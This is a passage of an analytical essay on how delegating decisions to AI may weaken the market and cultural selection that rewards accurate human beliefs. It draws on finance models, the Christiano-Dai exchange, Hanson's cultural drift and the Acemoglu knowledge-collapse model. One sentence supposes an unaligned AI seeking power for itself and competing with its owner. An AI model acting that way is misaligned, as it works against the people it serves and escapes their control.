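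### Where selection was already weak

The theorems' conditions often fail. Blume and Easley describe how traders with less accurate beliefs can gain wealth when markets are incomplete. Traders who are too optimistic about an asset bid up its price. Well-informed traders may then sensibly save less and spend more now, and the optimists, who save more, end up with the wealth. Selection among firms can also fail, because a firm that maximises the profit it expects to pay its owners keeps only limited reserves, so a run of bad luck can bankrupt it. And nobody can place a large bet on most questions of ethics or military doctrine.

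Some people even make money from their mistakes. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) models "noise traders", who mistake worthless signals, such as a stockbroker's hunch, for information. Their changing moods make an asset's price unpredictable. Well-informed investors hold less of the asset because they might have to sell when noise traders are pessimistic, and this weaker demand lowers its price. Moderately optimistic noise traders hold more of it and can earn a higher average return than the well-informed investors. If they are too optimistic, they push the price up so far that the advantage disappears.

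A higher average return does not guarantee survival. De Long and colleagues pointed out that a few noise traders might become very rich while almost all ended up poor. In a later paper, *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, they found that noise traders who misjudge risk could be almost certain to end up with most of the wealth if their trades did not affect prices. Blume and Easley object that this assumption leaves nobody to exploit the noise traders' errors.

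The 1990 paper's more persuasive explanation for how noise traders could survive is imitation. When new investors copy whichever strategy recently made the most money, without allowing for the risk it took, noise traders do not inevitably lose influence. A pension fund can make this mistake when it picks a manager based on last year's returns, and it could make the same mistake when picking an AI.

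The theorems also describe what happens after an unlimited time. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) models a market in which people die and are replaced by newcomers who know nothing of the past, and in which the odds themselves depend on public opinion. The market does not favour people with accurate beliefs, and lucky, bold bets create large fortunes even though everyone receives the same income. We can learn little about people's judgement from fortunes they won by luck or inherited from a shrewd grandparent.

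People also win power without being right about much. Programmable Mutter's *Dictators are plagued by information problems too* notes that party advisers have told new members of the US House of Representatives to spend four hours a day raising money. In China, officials' promotions long depended heavily on local economic growth. Building unwanted housing raised the growth figures, and ambitious officials had often moved to better posts before anyone had to pay the debts. AI could also supply the skills that help people raise money or win promotion, but neither competition selected strongly for accurate beliefs in the first place.

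The loss of selection, like the loss of incentives, would therefore matter most in finance and in businesses where mistakes quickly cost money. Competition between societies may also have selected for accurate beliefs, but economists have no comparable theorem about it.

### Index funds as an early case

Millions of investors have already stopped relying on their own beliefs about companies. An index fund buys the shares on a list, such as the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500, usually in proportion to their market value. Nobody at the fund judges whether a company is worth its price. An investor who is wrong about what the chip maker Nvidia sells, but leaves her fund alone, earns the same return as an analyst who owns the same fund and has studied the chip industry for years.

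Under Easley and colleagues' formulas, an investor's share of total wealth changes only when her bets differ from market prices. Someone who holds the whole market in proportion to its prices therefore keeps the same share, before fees, regardless of what happens or what she believes.

This approach, called passive investing, has grown quickly. Powell's *How much passive investing is too much?* reports that passive funds held 0.44% of the US stock market in 1993 and 16% by 2021. A broader count that includes institutions' own index portfolios put the 2021 share at a third. *Powering Past Peak Passive* (2024) reports that by the end of 2023, stock index funds held more assets than actively managed stock funds.

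Index investors rely on other people's research, which reaches them through prices. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why that research should continue. If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody could recover the cost of research, so nobody would do it and prices would stop reflecting that information. Prices must therefore stay inaccurate enough for research to be profitable. When some investors give up research, prices become less accurate, the remaining researchers earn more, and their profits draw others back.

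In practice the correction seems to be partial. *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* (Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche, 2025) estimates that when other investors react less to prices, large US investors trade more aggressively, which makes up for about two-thirds of the change. Active investing fell by 32% over 20 years, and because about a third of the effect was not offset, investors' demand for individual shares became about 11% less responsive to price. The paper lists obstacles to a full correction. For example, new strategies may require new information, and many fund managers have mandates that limit what they can buy.

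Researchers disagree about whether prices have become less accurate. Sammon (2025), in *Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness*, found that 30 years of growth in passive ownership made share prices less informative before earnings announcements, by about a quarter of the average level. A study summarised by Alpha Architect (2023), an asset manager's blog, found that index investing reduced views of companies' official filings by 14.1% and analyst reports by 10.8%, but did not change three measures of price efficiency. Liang and Hu (2026) found an improvement. When companies joined the S&P 500 and passive institutions bought more of their shares, the companies disclosed more and their share prices reacted more fully to earnings announcements.

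These findings may be compatible, because investors could do less research before an announcement and still react promptly once the news is public. A stronger reaction on the day could mean that fewer people had worked out the news beforehand. If so, passive investing has mainly reduced the kind of knowledge that takes effort to find. Share prices can also become inaccurate in other ways. Powell describes work by Hao Jiang, Dimitri Vayanos and Lu Zheng, who estimate that passive investing made the shares of companies that stayed among the 50 largest in the S&P 500 rise 29% more than the index between 1996 and 2020. Their theoretical model, though, produces a difference of at most 4%.

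*Don't Blame Indexing for Your Problems* (Lamont, 2026) argues that the share of the market held by passive investors matters much less than whether enough of the remaining investors have good incentives and can act on their views. Lamont sees no level of passive ownership short of 100% that would obviously break the market.

### Would the correction work with AI?

Powell reports that active fund managers are not finding it easier to beat the market, as they should be if research pays more when others abandon it. In 2025, 79% of active funds that invest in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500. One possible reason is that an informed trader can only profit from someone less informed. The investment blog Monevator describes a "doom loop", in which active investing gets harder as the people who used to lose money switch to index funds. Grossman and Stiglitz's correction therefore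 depends on who gives up research. The remaining investors find more mistakes to exploit if careful investors leave, but fewer if careless ones do.

AI could correct careless people's mistakes while leaving those people in the market. In the two-trader example, the accurate trader's wealth initially grows by about 2.3% a round because the overconfident trader bets badly. Once an AI places nine-tenths of her bets, his wealth grows by about 0.02% a round. He then has about a hundredth as much to gain from knowing the odds, so he too may stop studying them.

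Even when mistakes in prices make research profitable, the profit goes to whoever can do the research most cheaply. If human investors stop studying companies and prices become less accurate, a fund can run more copies of an AI analyst for less than it would cost to train a person. Prices would become accurate again, but the fund's clients would know no more than before. Until now, this process has kept some people well informed only because people had to do the research.

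Human research would still be profitable wherever AI systems made errors that people could spot, which might happen if most investors used similar models with the same flaw. Market selection offers little protection against such an error. Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* shows that when one trader's beliefs are closer to the truth than anyone else's, and all traders are equally patient, the price ends up reflecting that trader's beliefs, including any errors. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* adds that this process destroys the accuracy a crowd gains when its members' opposite errors cancel out. A person with the skill to notice the AI's mistake could profit by betting against it, but she would need enough money to wait until prices corrected.

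The correction also requires an asset with a market price. When an investor stops studying a company, its shares may end up too cheap, and someone who finds this out can make money by buying them. Nobody can make a similar trade when a general stops studying the enemy.

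## Whether human reasoning stays sound without competition

Markets move wealth towards people with accurate beliefs, but only on questions people can bet on. People also compete for votes, followers, land and military strength, and this competition may have kept human reasoning sound on questions that markets don't cover. In a 2021 post, Paul Christiano proposed that AI should take over nearly all of this competition. He favoured the idea but worried about how it would affect people's judgement.

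### Letting AI do the competing

Christiano distinguishes *deliberation* from *competition*. Deliberation means working out what is true and what we want, for example by learning about the world, talking through disagreements and finding better methods. Competition means contending for money, power and security, whether by building factories, running political campaigns or fighting wars. He fears that competition distorts deliberation. People trying to win adopt whichever ideology spreads best and rely on whichever AI is available first, even if they don't trust its judgement more than their own. He expects competition to become faster and more complicated as AI systems join it.

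Christiano imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob, who could agree to stop competing until they had worked out what they wanted. They would have to halt economic growth as well as fighting, since either could later turn extra wealth into an advantage. He thinks such an ambitious truce is uncertain and a long way off. In the meantime, he would *decouple* competing from working out what they want. Alice and Bob would each have an AI that makes money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe. They would think at their own pace, then tell their AIs how to use the influence they had built up. The AIs would have to be *aligned*, meaning that they try to do what their owners intend, because an AI that sought power for itself would end up competing with its owner.

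The delegated share, d, would then be 1 for every decision that affects Alice's power. She would decide only what to use the power for.

Christiano doubts that the separation could be complete. Alice has to talk to Bob to learn from him, and each conversation gives him a chance to manipulate her. A reader of the post added that in a strange enough conflict, Alice might have to think about the conflict to know what she wanted her AI to do. If Alice and Bob talk slowly while their AIs compete at full speed, one of them may also become far stronger before they agree on anything, and then have less reason to compromise. Christiano imagined deliberation lasting ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but conceded that even this might not be realistic.

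### Alice, Bob and Charlie

If decoupling worked perfectly, people's resources would not depend on how well they thought. Christiano gives three examples of people who would keep resources they would normally lose to competitors.

Alice doesn't care what happens to her wealth and never wants to think about it seriously. Normally, people who cared more about future influence would overtake her. She would lose ground without holding any false belief, much like an impatient investor who spends her returns instead of reinvesting them.

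Bob's community forms beliefs in deeply dysfunctional ways, so its members keep getting facts wrong and also reach insane conclusions about what to do with their resources. Christiano expects communities with more accurate views would normally outcompete them. Bob's case is the closest to Finnveden's concern, but it combines two errors that affect a community's competitiveness differently. A community soon becomes poorer or weaker if it misjudges how to build bridges or train soldiers. If it does both well but spends its surplus on monuments that nobody will like, it loses ground only if its rivals put their own surplus into growth.

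Suppose Charlie is careless and, given enough time, will build a misaligned AI or go mad. Competition would gradually shift resources to more careful people, whereas a long period of reflection protected from competition gives careless people like Charlie more time to make an irreversible mistake. If Charlie has a 1% chance of making one each year, the chance of at least one is 26% over 30 years and 95% over 300.

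Christiano writes that he is often grateful that some dysfunctional norms will probably become obsolete, and he finds it a bit scary to imagine a world where the only remedy is "waiting for someone to snap out of it". He doesn't regard competition as a robust safeguard. A careful person could get some of its benefit by noticing which of their choices would have put them at a disadvantage in real competition and asking whether they still endorse them. But he suspects that most people are not careful enough to manage without outside discipline, and he hopes that society can keep some safer forms of competition.

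### What Dai thinks competition has been doing

Wei Dai replied that the problem might be worse. He suggested that people may have reasoned as well as they have only because of competition, and that hardly anyone knows how to do so without it. Dai traced current norms for forming beliefs to the European Enlightenment, the 17th- and 18th-century movement that put evidence and open argument above authority. In his account, these norms spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. He thought that without such pressure, societies could quickly revert to their earlier norms.

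Christiano saw this as a difference of degree. The optimistic view is that competition weeds out the few people who go wrong, while the pessimistic view is that nearly everyone goes wrong and only competition makes progress possible. He found little evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread. He considered whether communist China had changed course only because it failed to solve basic practical problems, but saw little support for generalizing from this. He also noted that many scenarios of severe backsliding depend on violence and insecure property, which decoupling is meant to protect people from.

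Dai answered that direct evidence of permanent backsliding is hard to find because nobody can see the far future, so he gave examples from around him. In local policy debates, people had begun to judge arguments by the speaker's race and sex. On the other side of politics, several people close to him were certain that Donald Trump's opponents had stolen the 2020 election. One of them, whom he had trusted with much of his money, feared for Dai's life because he was going to get a COVID vaccine. These are anecdotes from a society that is still competitive. Either competition protects reasoning less than Dai supposes, or rich countries have already lost much of the competitive pressure that once protected it.

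Dai also suggested how norms might decay without anyone attacking them. He borrowed Hanson's comparison of beliefs with clothes. If people choose beliefs partly for show, their standards of good reasoning can change as fashions do. Some groups may have hit on effective standards by luck, and competition then spread those groups' influence. Without competition, standards would keep changing, but nothing would favour the effective ones. Random change would probably damage a good practice, because there are many more ways to check evidence badly than well, though it need not make a poor practice worse.

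New technology can also disrupt norms unintentionally, and Dai gives cable news and social media as examples. Christiano's plan partly addresses this, because he expects people to shield their thinking from new technology until they are ready for it. Dai doubted that many would choose to, and thought society might never recover from the changes that had already happened.

The exchange also raised the possibility that people who speak partly to win careers and allies would lose their reason to take part in much of public discussion if AI assistants took over the competition for resources. A scholar who no longer needs to impress a hiring committee might write more honestly, or stop writing. But an AI could earn her an income more easily than it could win her colleagues' admiration, so people may go on competing for status. In a later comment, Dai said that morality is largely a status game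 and that people avoid discussing this because nobody gains status by admitting it.

### Did rivalry spread good reasoning?

Some historical evidence supports Dai's premise. The economic historian Joel Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on why growth became continuous over the last two centuries. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025) summarises his finding that innovations keep following one another only if people can explain scientifically why they work, and notes his emphasis on openness to new ideas. Econlib connects this openness to rivalry between European states. None of these states was particularly large, and thinkers whose ideas were suppressed in one could move to another. Descartes and the philosopher Pierre Bayle left France, and Hobbes and Locke both left England for a time. Chinese thinkers lived under a single government and could not escape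 suppression this way.

Political division alone was not enough. The Middle East had rival states but lacked Europe's shared scholarly culture and means of spreading ideas. European scholars wrote to one another across borders in a network called the Republic of Letters, and Britain also had many skilled craftsmen who could turn theories into machines.

This evidence supports a somewhat different mechanism from Dai's. European rulers failed to suppress new ideas because the people who held them could leave, so good philosophy could survive without rulers losing wars over bad philosophy. A decoupled world could keep this benefit if people remained free to move between communities, even if no community could conquer another.

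Dai's mechanism fits the later spread of European methods better. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by a blogger who interviewed Hanson, suggests that by 1870 other states had realised they must copy Britain or perish, and so adopted its suits and lawns along with its technology. In the 1850s, for example, American warships pressed Japan to open its ports. In 1868 Japan's new government promised to seek knowledge throughout the world to strengthen imperial rule, and it later hired foreign engineers and founded modern universities. Its schools also taught children that the emperor was descended from the sun goddess, which helped unite the country behind him. Competition with the West gave Japan's rulers reasons to promote both modern chemistry and a myth. The emperor disclaimed his divinity only in 1946, after Japan had lost a war and come under American occupation.

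*The evolution of misbelief* (2009) examines the same puzzle in individuals. It starts from the presumption that true beliefs help people survive and looks for exceptions. Some false beliefs, such as delusions, occur when the mind malfunctions, while others occur when it is working normally. The paper considers several kinds of false belief that evolution might have favoured for their own sake and finds that only positive illusions qualify, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities. This finding covers only beliefs that biological evolution produced, and governments can also invent useful falsehoods on purpose. In wartime, a state needs accurate beliefs about the range of the enemy's guns, but it may gain recruits by lying about who started the war.

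Soviet biology offers a test of whether a false doctrine ends when it causes its holders to lose power. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and claimed that farmers could alter the heredity of crops by changing their growing conditions. Stalin backed him, and in 1948 the Soviet agricultural academy condemned genetics. Lysenko's most prominent critic, the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, had already died in prison. Lysenko's theories were useless for breeding better crops, but the doctrine was still in force when Stalin died in office in 1953, and his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, also supported Lysenko. Lysenko lost control of his research institute only in 1965, a few months after Khrushchev's party colleagues removed him from power.

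Khrushchev's rivals complained about his farm policy, and a bad harvest in 1963 had forced the Soviet Union to buy grain abroad. Errors about agriculture may therefore have helped bring down Khrushchev, who had protected Lysenko. But his rivals had many other grievances, and correcting the errors took about three decades. Competition with the West did not force an earlier correction, because the country could remain a superpower despite poor harvests.

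Physics fared differently. Soviet officials planned a conference in 1949 to denounce "idealism" in modern physics, then cancelled it. Physicists later said that the scientists building the atomic bomb had warned they could not do it without relativity and quantum mechanics. This account is hard to confirm, but it fits the incentives. Stalin would have noticed a failed bomb at once, and it would have weakened him against the United States. Bad biology, by contrast, mostly hurt farmers and consumers, and its effects were easy to blame on weather or sabotage.

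Mao Zedong's China also suggests that leaders can stay in power after terrible errors. The Great Leap Forward, his attempt to industrialise the countryside quickly, contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. He lost some influence for a few years but remained the country's leader until he died in 1976, and major economic reform began two years later. In both countries, a change of leader brought about much of the correction that the selection effect would attribute to competition. Death removes even rulers whom no rival can defeat, but if AI greatly extended human life, that slower correction would weaken too.

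### Hanson's cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks selection pressure on human culture had weakened badly before AI could take over anyone's decisions. He discussed the argument in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 235 Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), and *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes a later version at length. He argues that cultures improve when people copy successful behaviour, much as species improve through natural selection. Such improvement requires enough different cultures, and enough selection between them, to keep up with environmental change and *cultural drift*, by which he means change that selection does not guide.

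Hanson argues that all of these conditions have worsened. Nation states absorbed hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones, whose elites have since merged into a single world culture. Cultures hardly ever die now because of peace, health and wealth. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. The main pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect. He exempts technology and business practices, which individual firms can easily vary, and is concerned with norms that a whole society has to change together.

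*Studies On Slack* (2020) helps to explain why competition between groups matters even when competition within them does harm. It describes hypothetical eyeless animals that could evolve an eye made of three parts. Each part raises an animal's food needs by 1% and is useless without the others. Under intense competition, animals with one part die out, so none evolves a working eye. They need some relief from competition, which the essay calls "slack", to survive the stages before the eye works. With no competition at all, a few animals might develop eyes by chance, but eyes would not spread.

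A researcher faces a similar problem when an ambitious project will produce nothing for years and a rival can publish five fashionable papers by the next annual review. Tenure gives the researcher slack, but universities still compete with one another for reputation, so they have a reason to find out whether tenure produces better research. Christiano's proposal would give everyone slack for deliberation. But if it protected whole communities as well as their members, it would remove the competition that shows which communities use their slack well.

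Hanson made a related argument years earlier in *This is the Dream Time*. He predicted that our distant descendants would live near subsistence and see our era as the one in which delusions drove history. One reason he gave was that rich people have "larger buffers of wealth to cushion our mistakes" and can live long and happily while acting on crazy beliefs. Our ancestors also had many misconceptions, but these rarely did them much harm because they suited the world of the time. Hanson has since written that the essay came close to his current view but that he had let the question of delusions distract him. The older essay is still more relevant to the effects of delegation, because an AI that manages its owner's affairs well would enlarge her buffer and could make it last her whole life.

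*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, one of several critiques of it, asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If Amish culture replaces today's liberal culture because the Amish have many children, selection is working as it should, and the loss matters only to people who like liberal culture. Hanson replied that this is his point, since people who valued Roman culture should have wanted to prevent its fall.

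Others doubt Hanson's forecast that innovation will stop in 50 to 100 years as populations shrink. The anthropologist Robert Boyd, quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, thinks scientific institutions have made progress much less dependent on population size. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going but doubts it will arrive in time. That doubt is less plausible now, given Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. But even if AI kept innovation going, it would not help restore selection between cultures.

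Some of Hanson's readers object that a bad idea can disappear without the people who hold it dying out, and much faster, because people can drop a belief in an afternoon. Others point out that the internet lets new subcultures form among people who live far apart. Both processes could correct errors without conquest or famine, although people may also copy a subculture because it entertains or flatters them.

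Hanson holds truth-seeking sacred, but he also expects that it will probably not survive when innovation falls and people are poor again. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* disagrees because truth-seeking seems useful enough for a society to keep, and suggests that institutions like monasteries could preserve it through a dark age. If Hanson is right, restoring strong selection would not restore careful reasoning, because a culture can grow by raising many children who never question it.

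### How fast would good practices disappear?

A calculation with invented figures shows how selection and drift combine. Suppose that communities which check their beliefs carefully grow 20% more influential each decade, relative to careless ones. Suppose also that communities holding 2% of the careful group's influence become careless each decade. If careless communities never recover, the two effects balance when careful communities hold 88% of all influence.

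Suppose now that AI makes a share d of the decisions that determine influence, and that the careful communities' advantage shrinks in proportion. The last column also includes recovery, in which careless communities holding 1% of the careless group's influence become careful again each decade.

| Delegated share (d) | Advantage of careful communities per decade | Their long-run share of influence, no recovery | Their long-run share, with 1% recovery |
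|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 88% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 78% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 58% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 0% | 49% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 33% |

If careless communities never regain good practices, careful communities eventually disappear once their advantage falls to about the rate of drift, but even a little recovery prevents this. When AI makes all the decisions, the long-run share of careful communities depends only on how often communities lose good practices and how often they regain them. If 18% of the careless group recovered each decade, careful communities would end up with 90% of influence even if competition gave them no advantage.

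With full delegation and no recovery, careful communities would take about 340 years to lose half their influence. Over the 30 years or so that Christiano had in mind, they would lose about 6% of it. If drift were ten times faster, as Dai's examples of cable news and social media might suggest, they would lose almost half in that time. Slow drift would therefore be a serious danger mainly if deliberation lasted for centuries, or if people used AI to make a temporary error permanent.

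### Two guesses at the loss

Dai asked Christiano how much of the future's potential value people would lose by failing to deliberate correctly. He was thinking of people who never give up a bad idea, or who pick one up from others and then ask their AIs to lock it in. Dai guessed that the loss would easily exceed 50%.

Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to "hard" ones. He thought that competitive discipline might halve the easy losses but would not help with most of the hard ones. On these figures, competition would prevent roughly a quarter of the total loss. He attributed most of the easy losses to people's ability to lock in a mistaken view rather than to poor reasoning itself. He still rated bad deliberation as about as important a problem as AI alignment, and guessed that it received between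 a tenth and a hundredth of the investment that alignment did.

Neither man derived his number from data. Dai's guess also covers every kind of failed deliberation, so it doesn't show how much of the loss he would blame on the end of competition. Dai thought Christiano's figures implied that almost everyone would eventually abandon their bad ideas, and asked what would make them do so. His question concerns the size of the recovery rate in the table.

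Dai has remained pessimistic, writing in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, that the vast majority of people seem to lack both the raw ability and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. A survey that David Althaus describes in a reply there suggests what could go wrong. He and his colleagues asked more than 1,000 people in several countries whether they agreed with statements such as that they would make deserving people feel unbearable pain forever if they could. About 10–14% of Americans and 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently agreed. Althaus warns that online surveys are notoriously unreliable on such abstract questions, and people who tick a box might never act on it. But if even a few of them meant it, a world that secured everyone's resources would also secure the resources of people who want to inflict such pain.

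Dai's own experience suggests what might help people recover. He attributes most of his scepticism about his own ideas to his early work in cryptography, the design of codes that outsiders can't break. He would think a scheme was secure, and before long someone would find a clear flaw in it. To correct him, rivals needed only a reason to look for his mistakes and a way to prove them, not the power to conquer him or take his savings. People could keep contests like this going while AI managed their wealth, at least in subjects where mistakes are easy to demonstrate.

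Human reasoning in philosophy usually isn't sound. The philosopher Elliott Thornley hopes that AI assistants could make up for this by mapping each position, the objections to it, and the replies to those objections. Dai counters that the number of possible arguments grows exponentially, and that philosophers who have read the same literature still reach opposite conclusions. Military or commercial success has never settled philosophical questions either.

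## How AI advice lowers learning effort and drains shared knowledge

With or without competition, a person has less reason to find things out for herself once an adviser gives her advice good enough to accept. Economists studied this problem with human advisers long before AI, and newer models cover the case where everyone in a society gets such an adviser at once.

### A boss and her adviser

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to make a decision, from *real authority*, effective control over it. A boss who knows nothing about a project has the formal authority to overrule the subordinate who proposes it, but she approves it because she might otherwise pick something worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority.

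In their model, the boss earns a profit B from her favourite project. She finds out which project that is with probability E, and raising E takes time. Her subordinate also searches, succeeds with probability e, and proposes his own favourite. On average it earns her only a fraction c of B, because he also cares about his career and comfort. Her expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × c × B − cost of her search

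The benefit of searching harder is therefore proportional to (1 − c × e) × B. She gains less by finding out for herself the better her subordinate searches and the more closely his interests match hers.

Suppose the fund manager's analyst finds a good trade half the time, and his trades earn her 80% of what her own favourites would. The multiplier on her reward for studying the market is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If an AI finds a good trade 95% of the time, and its trades earn her 95% of what her favourites would, the multiplier is about 0.1. Her reward for studying the market falls by five-sixths, although she still signs off every trade.

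Aghion and Tirole find that a boss can gain from being too busy to check a human subordinate's work, because he searches harder when she is less likely to overrule him. If she gives him the formal right to decide, he works harder still, but she loses control and learns even less. An AI doesn't need this encouragement, so its owner can keep her veto without reducing its effort. But the veto protects her only if she knows enough to use it.

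In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) look at an employer who can give a decision to either an AI or a worker. The AI's choices fit the employer's aims better. The worker can learn useful things about the options, but only by making an effort, and has less reason to make it if the AI will decide anyway. An employer who wants that effort is more likely to let the worker decide, and may also spend less on making the AI reliable or even adopt one that may be biased.

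The employer accepts a worse AI because she benefits from what the worker learns. When people learn things that benefit strangers, nobody has the employer's reason to keep them learning.

### Two kinds of knowledge

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model how AI advice can reduce learning effort and shared knowledge. *General knowledge* is useful to a whole community and comes from many people's learning. For an investor, it includes how bonds work and how economies are doing. *Context-specific knowledge* is about one person's situation, such as when she will need her savings and how much risk she can bear. People often learn both at once. An investor who reads about bonds only to plan her own retirement also learns something that could help others.

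In each period of the model, each member of a new generation predicts two things: the state of the world, which is the same for everyone, and their own situation. A prediction succeeds if it falls within one unit of the truth. The model measures knowledge by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of the remaining error. G(p) is the chance that a prediction of precision p succeeds, which is 68% at a precision of 1 and 95% at a precision of 4.

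X is the precision of the community's general knowledge. Y is the precision of a person's knowledge of her own situation, which has three sources:

Y = 1 ÷ σ² + λI × e + τ

The first term is what she knows before learning anything, where σ² measures how much people's situations vary. The second is what she learns through effort e, where λI measures how much each unit of effort reveals. The third, τ, is the precision of the AI's advice about her situation. Her expected payoff is

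ΔG × G(X) + ΔX × G(X) × G(Y) − e^α ÷ α

ΔG is the value of getting the general part right on its own. For example, a doctor who knows medicine can give some basic treatment without a careful examination. ΔX is the extra value of getting both parts right. The personal part has no value on its own; a doctor who has noted every symptom can't do much without understanding the disease. The last term is the penalty for effort, and α, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply that penalty rises.

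She makes an effort up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it gained her:

ΔX × G(X) × λI × g(Y) = e^(α − 1)

Here g(Y) is how much her chance of success rises with a little more precision. It falls quickly as Y grows, from 0.24 at a precision of 1 to 0.05 at 3. AI advice raises Y, so her own effort adds less, and she tries less hard. More general knowledge (a higher X) instead encourages effort, because an investor who understands financial products better can make more use of knowing her own needs.

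Her own learning has a negligible effect on X, much as a single vote has a negligible effect on an election. But the learning of all N people in her community adds up, and the next generation inherits it:

1 ÷ next X = 1 ÷ (X + λG × N × e) + Σ²

λG measures how much each person's effort reveals about the world. Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods, for example through new diseases or financial products. Without fresh learning, general knowledge goes out of date.

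### A worked example

With α = 2, ΔX = λI = σ² = 1 and X = 4, the effort condition gives an effort of about 0.19 without AI. With AI advice of precision 2, effort falls to about 0.05, roughly a quarter as much. The person's chance of getting the personal part right still rises from about 73% to 92%. Her chance of getting both parts right rises from 69% to 88%, so nobody in this generation has a reason to give up the AI.

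Later generations inherit less general knowledge. The table shows where the community ends up at different levels of AI precision, based on invented values for the other quantities. ΔG is 0, so only getting both parts right has any value. Σ² is 0.05, and λG × N is about 5.2, which would keep X at 4 without AI.

| AI precision (τ) | Long-run effort | Long-run general knowledge (X) | General part right | Personal part right | Both right |
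|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 4.0 | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 2.8 | 91% | 85% | 77% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 84% | 92% | 77% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 68% | 97% | 66% |
| 8 | 0.0006 | 0.24 | 37% | 99.7% | 37% |

At a precision of 2, X falls to about 2.6 after five periods and eventually to 2. People's success rate falls from 88% to 77% but stays higher than it was without AI. At a precision of 4, people do slightly worse than they did without AI. At 8, they know their own situations almost perfectly but understand the world so poorly that they usually fail.

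Welfare can therefore fall as AI improves. Once the personal part is nearly certain, better advice helps little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm because less of it remains. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on how much people know about their situations beforehand, welfare rises with AI accuracy up to some level and falls beyond it. They use this result to make a case for limiting AI accuracy.

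### When knowledge collapses

*Effort elasticity* is how sharply people change their learning effort when its reward changes. In this model it equals 1 ÷ (α − 1), which is 1 in the worked example, so halving the reward halves effort. In that case, general knowledge shrinks as AI becomes more accurate and approaches zero if accuracy grows without limit, but it does not collapse, because some survives at any finite level of accuracy.

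*Knowledge collapse* is a lasting state in which general knowledge has fallen to zero. A society can get stuck in it only if the elasticity exceeds 4. If general knowledge is already very low and X falls to a hundredth of its level, people need only a ten-thousandth of the effort to maintain it, because vague knowledge loses little when the world changes. The reward for effort falls to a tenth. With an elasticity of 1, effort also falls to a tenth, which is far more than needed, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 4, effort falls to a ten-thousandth, exactly the amount needed. With an elasticity of 5, it falls to a hundred-thousandth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps falling.

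Above 4, a society's general knowledge settles at a high value if it starts above a critical level and falls to zero if it starts below. More accurate AI raises that critical level, and with sufficiently accurate AI, general knowledge falls to zero from any starting point.

If the elasticity is 5 and the example is rescaled so that X again stays at 4 without AI, the critical level is about 0.015, so only a society with very little general knowledge is in danger. With AI advice of precision 0.25, the critical level rises to about 0.25 and the stable level drops from 4 to about 1.3. At a precision of about 0.28, the stable level disappears and general knowledge falls to zero. The gradual losses before that point would give a society little warning of the collapse.

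In this model, sharing knowledge more widely always helps, because each person's learning reaches more people, but the gains diminish. For large communities, the AI precision at which collapse becomes certain grows only with the logarithm of the community's size, so a community would have to square its size to withstand twice the precision. The way people pool knowledge also matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting those beliefs reliably improves learning across a broad range of situations. In the same model, replacing several specialised systems with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

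### Can AI replenish general knowledge?

The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes this as the assumption most vulnerable to evidence and cites AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. By late 2026, AI had also proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

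Acemoglu and colleagues address part of this objection with an extension in which AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge every period. Knowledge then can't fall to zero, although more accurate personal advice still reduces it. But they hold the AI's contribution constant while its advice improves, and in practice the same technical progress would probably raise both. If AI in the worked example added one unit of precision each period, as much as everyone's learning used to add, X would stay at 4 even if nobody studied. With personal advice of precision 8, people would then get both parts right about 95% of the time, compared with 37% in the table.

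The possibility that AI will make discoveries itself is the most serious challenge to the model's pessimism, but it is a stronger challenge in some subjects than in others. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to discover most where a machine can check the answer, as in games, algorithms and formal proofs. A new theorem doesn't help an investor predict whether a government will default. The model also assumes that general knowledge reaches everyone without any effort on their part, but a person has to read about a discovery, or have it explained, before she understands it.

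AI could also make human learning more widely useful, for example by helping a programmer turn a one-off fix into clear instructions for others. Another extension models this by letting the effective size of the community grow as AI improves. In the worked example, general knowledge would still eventually run down if each extra unit of AI precision increased that size by less than about 65%.

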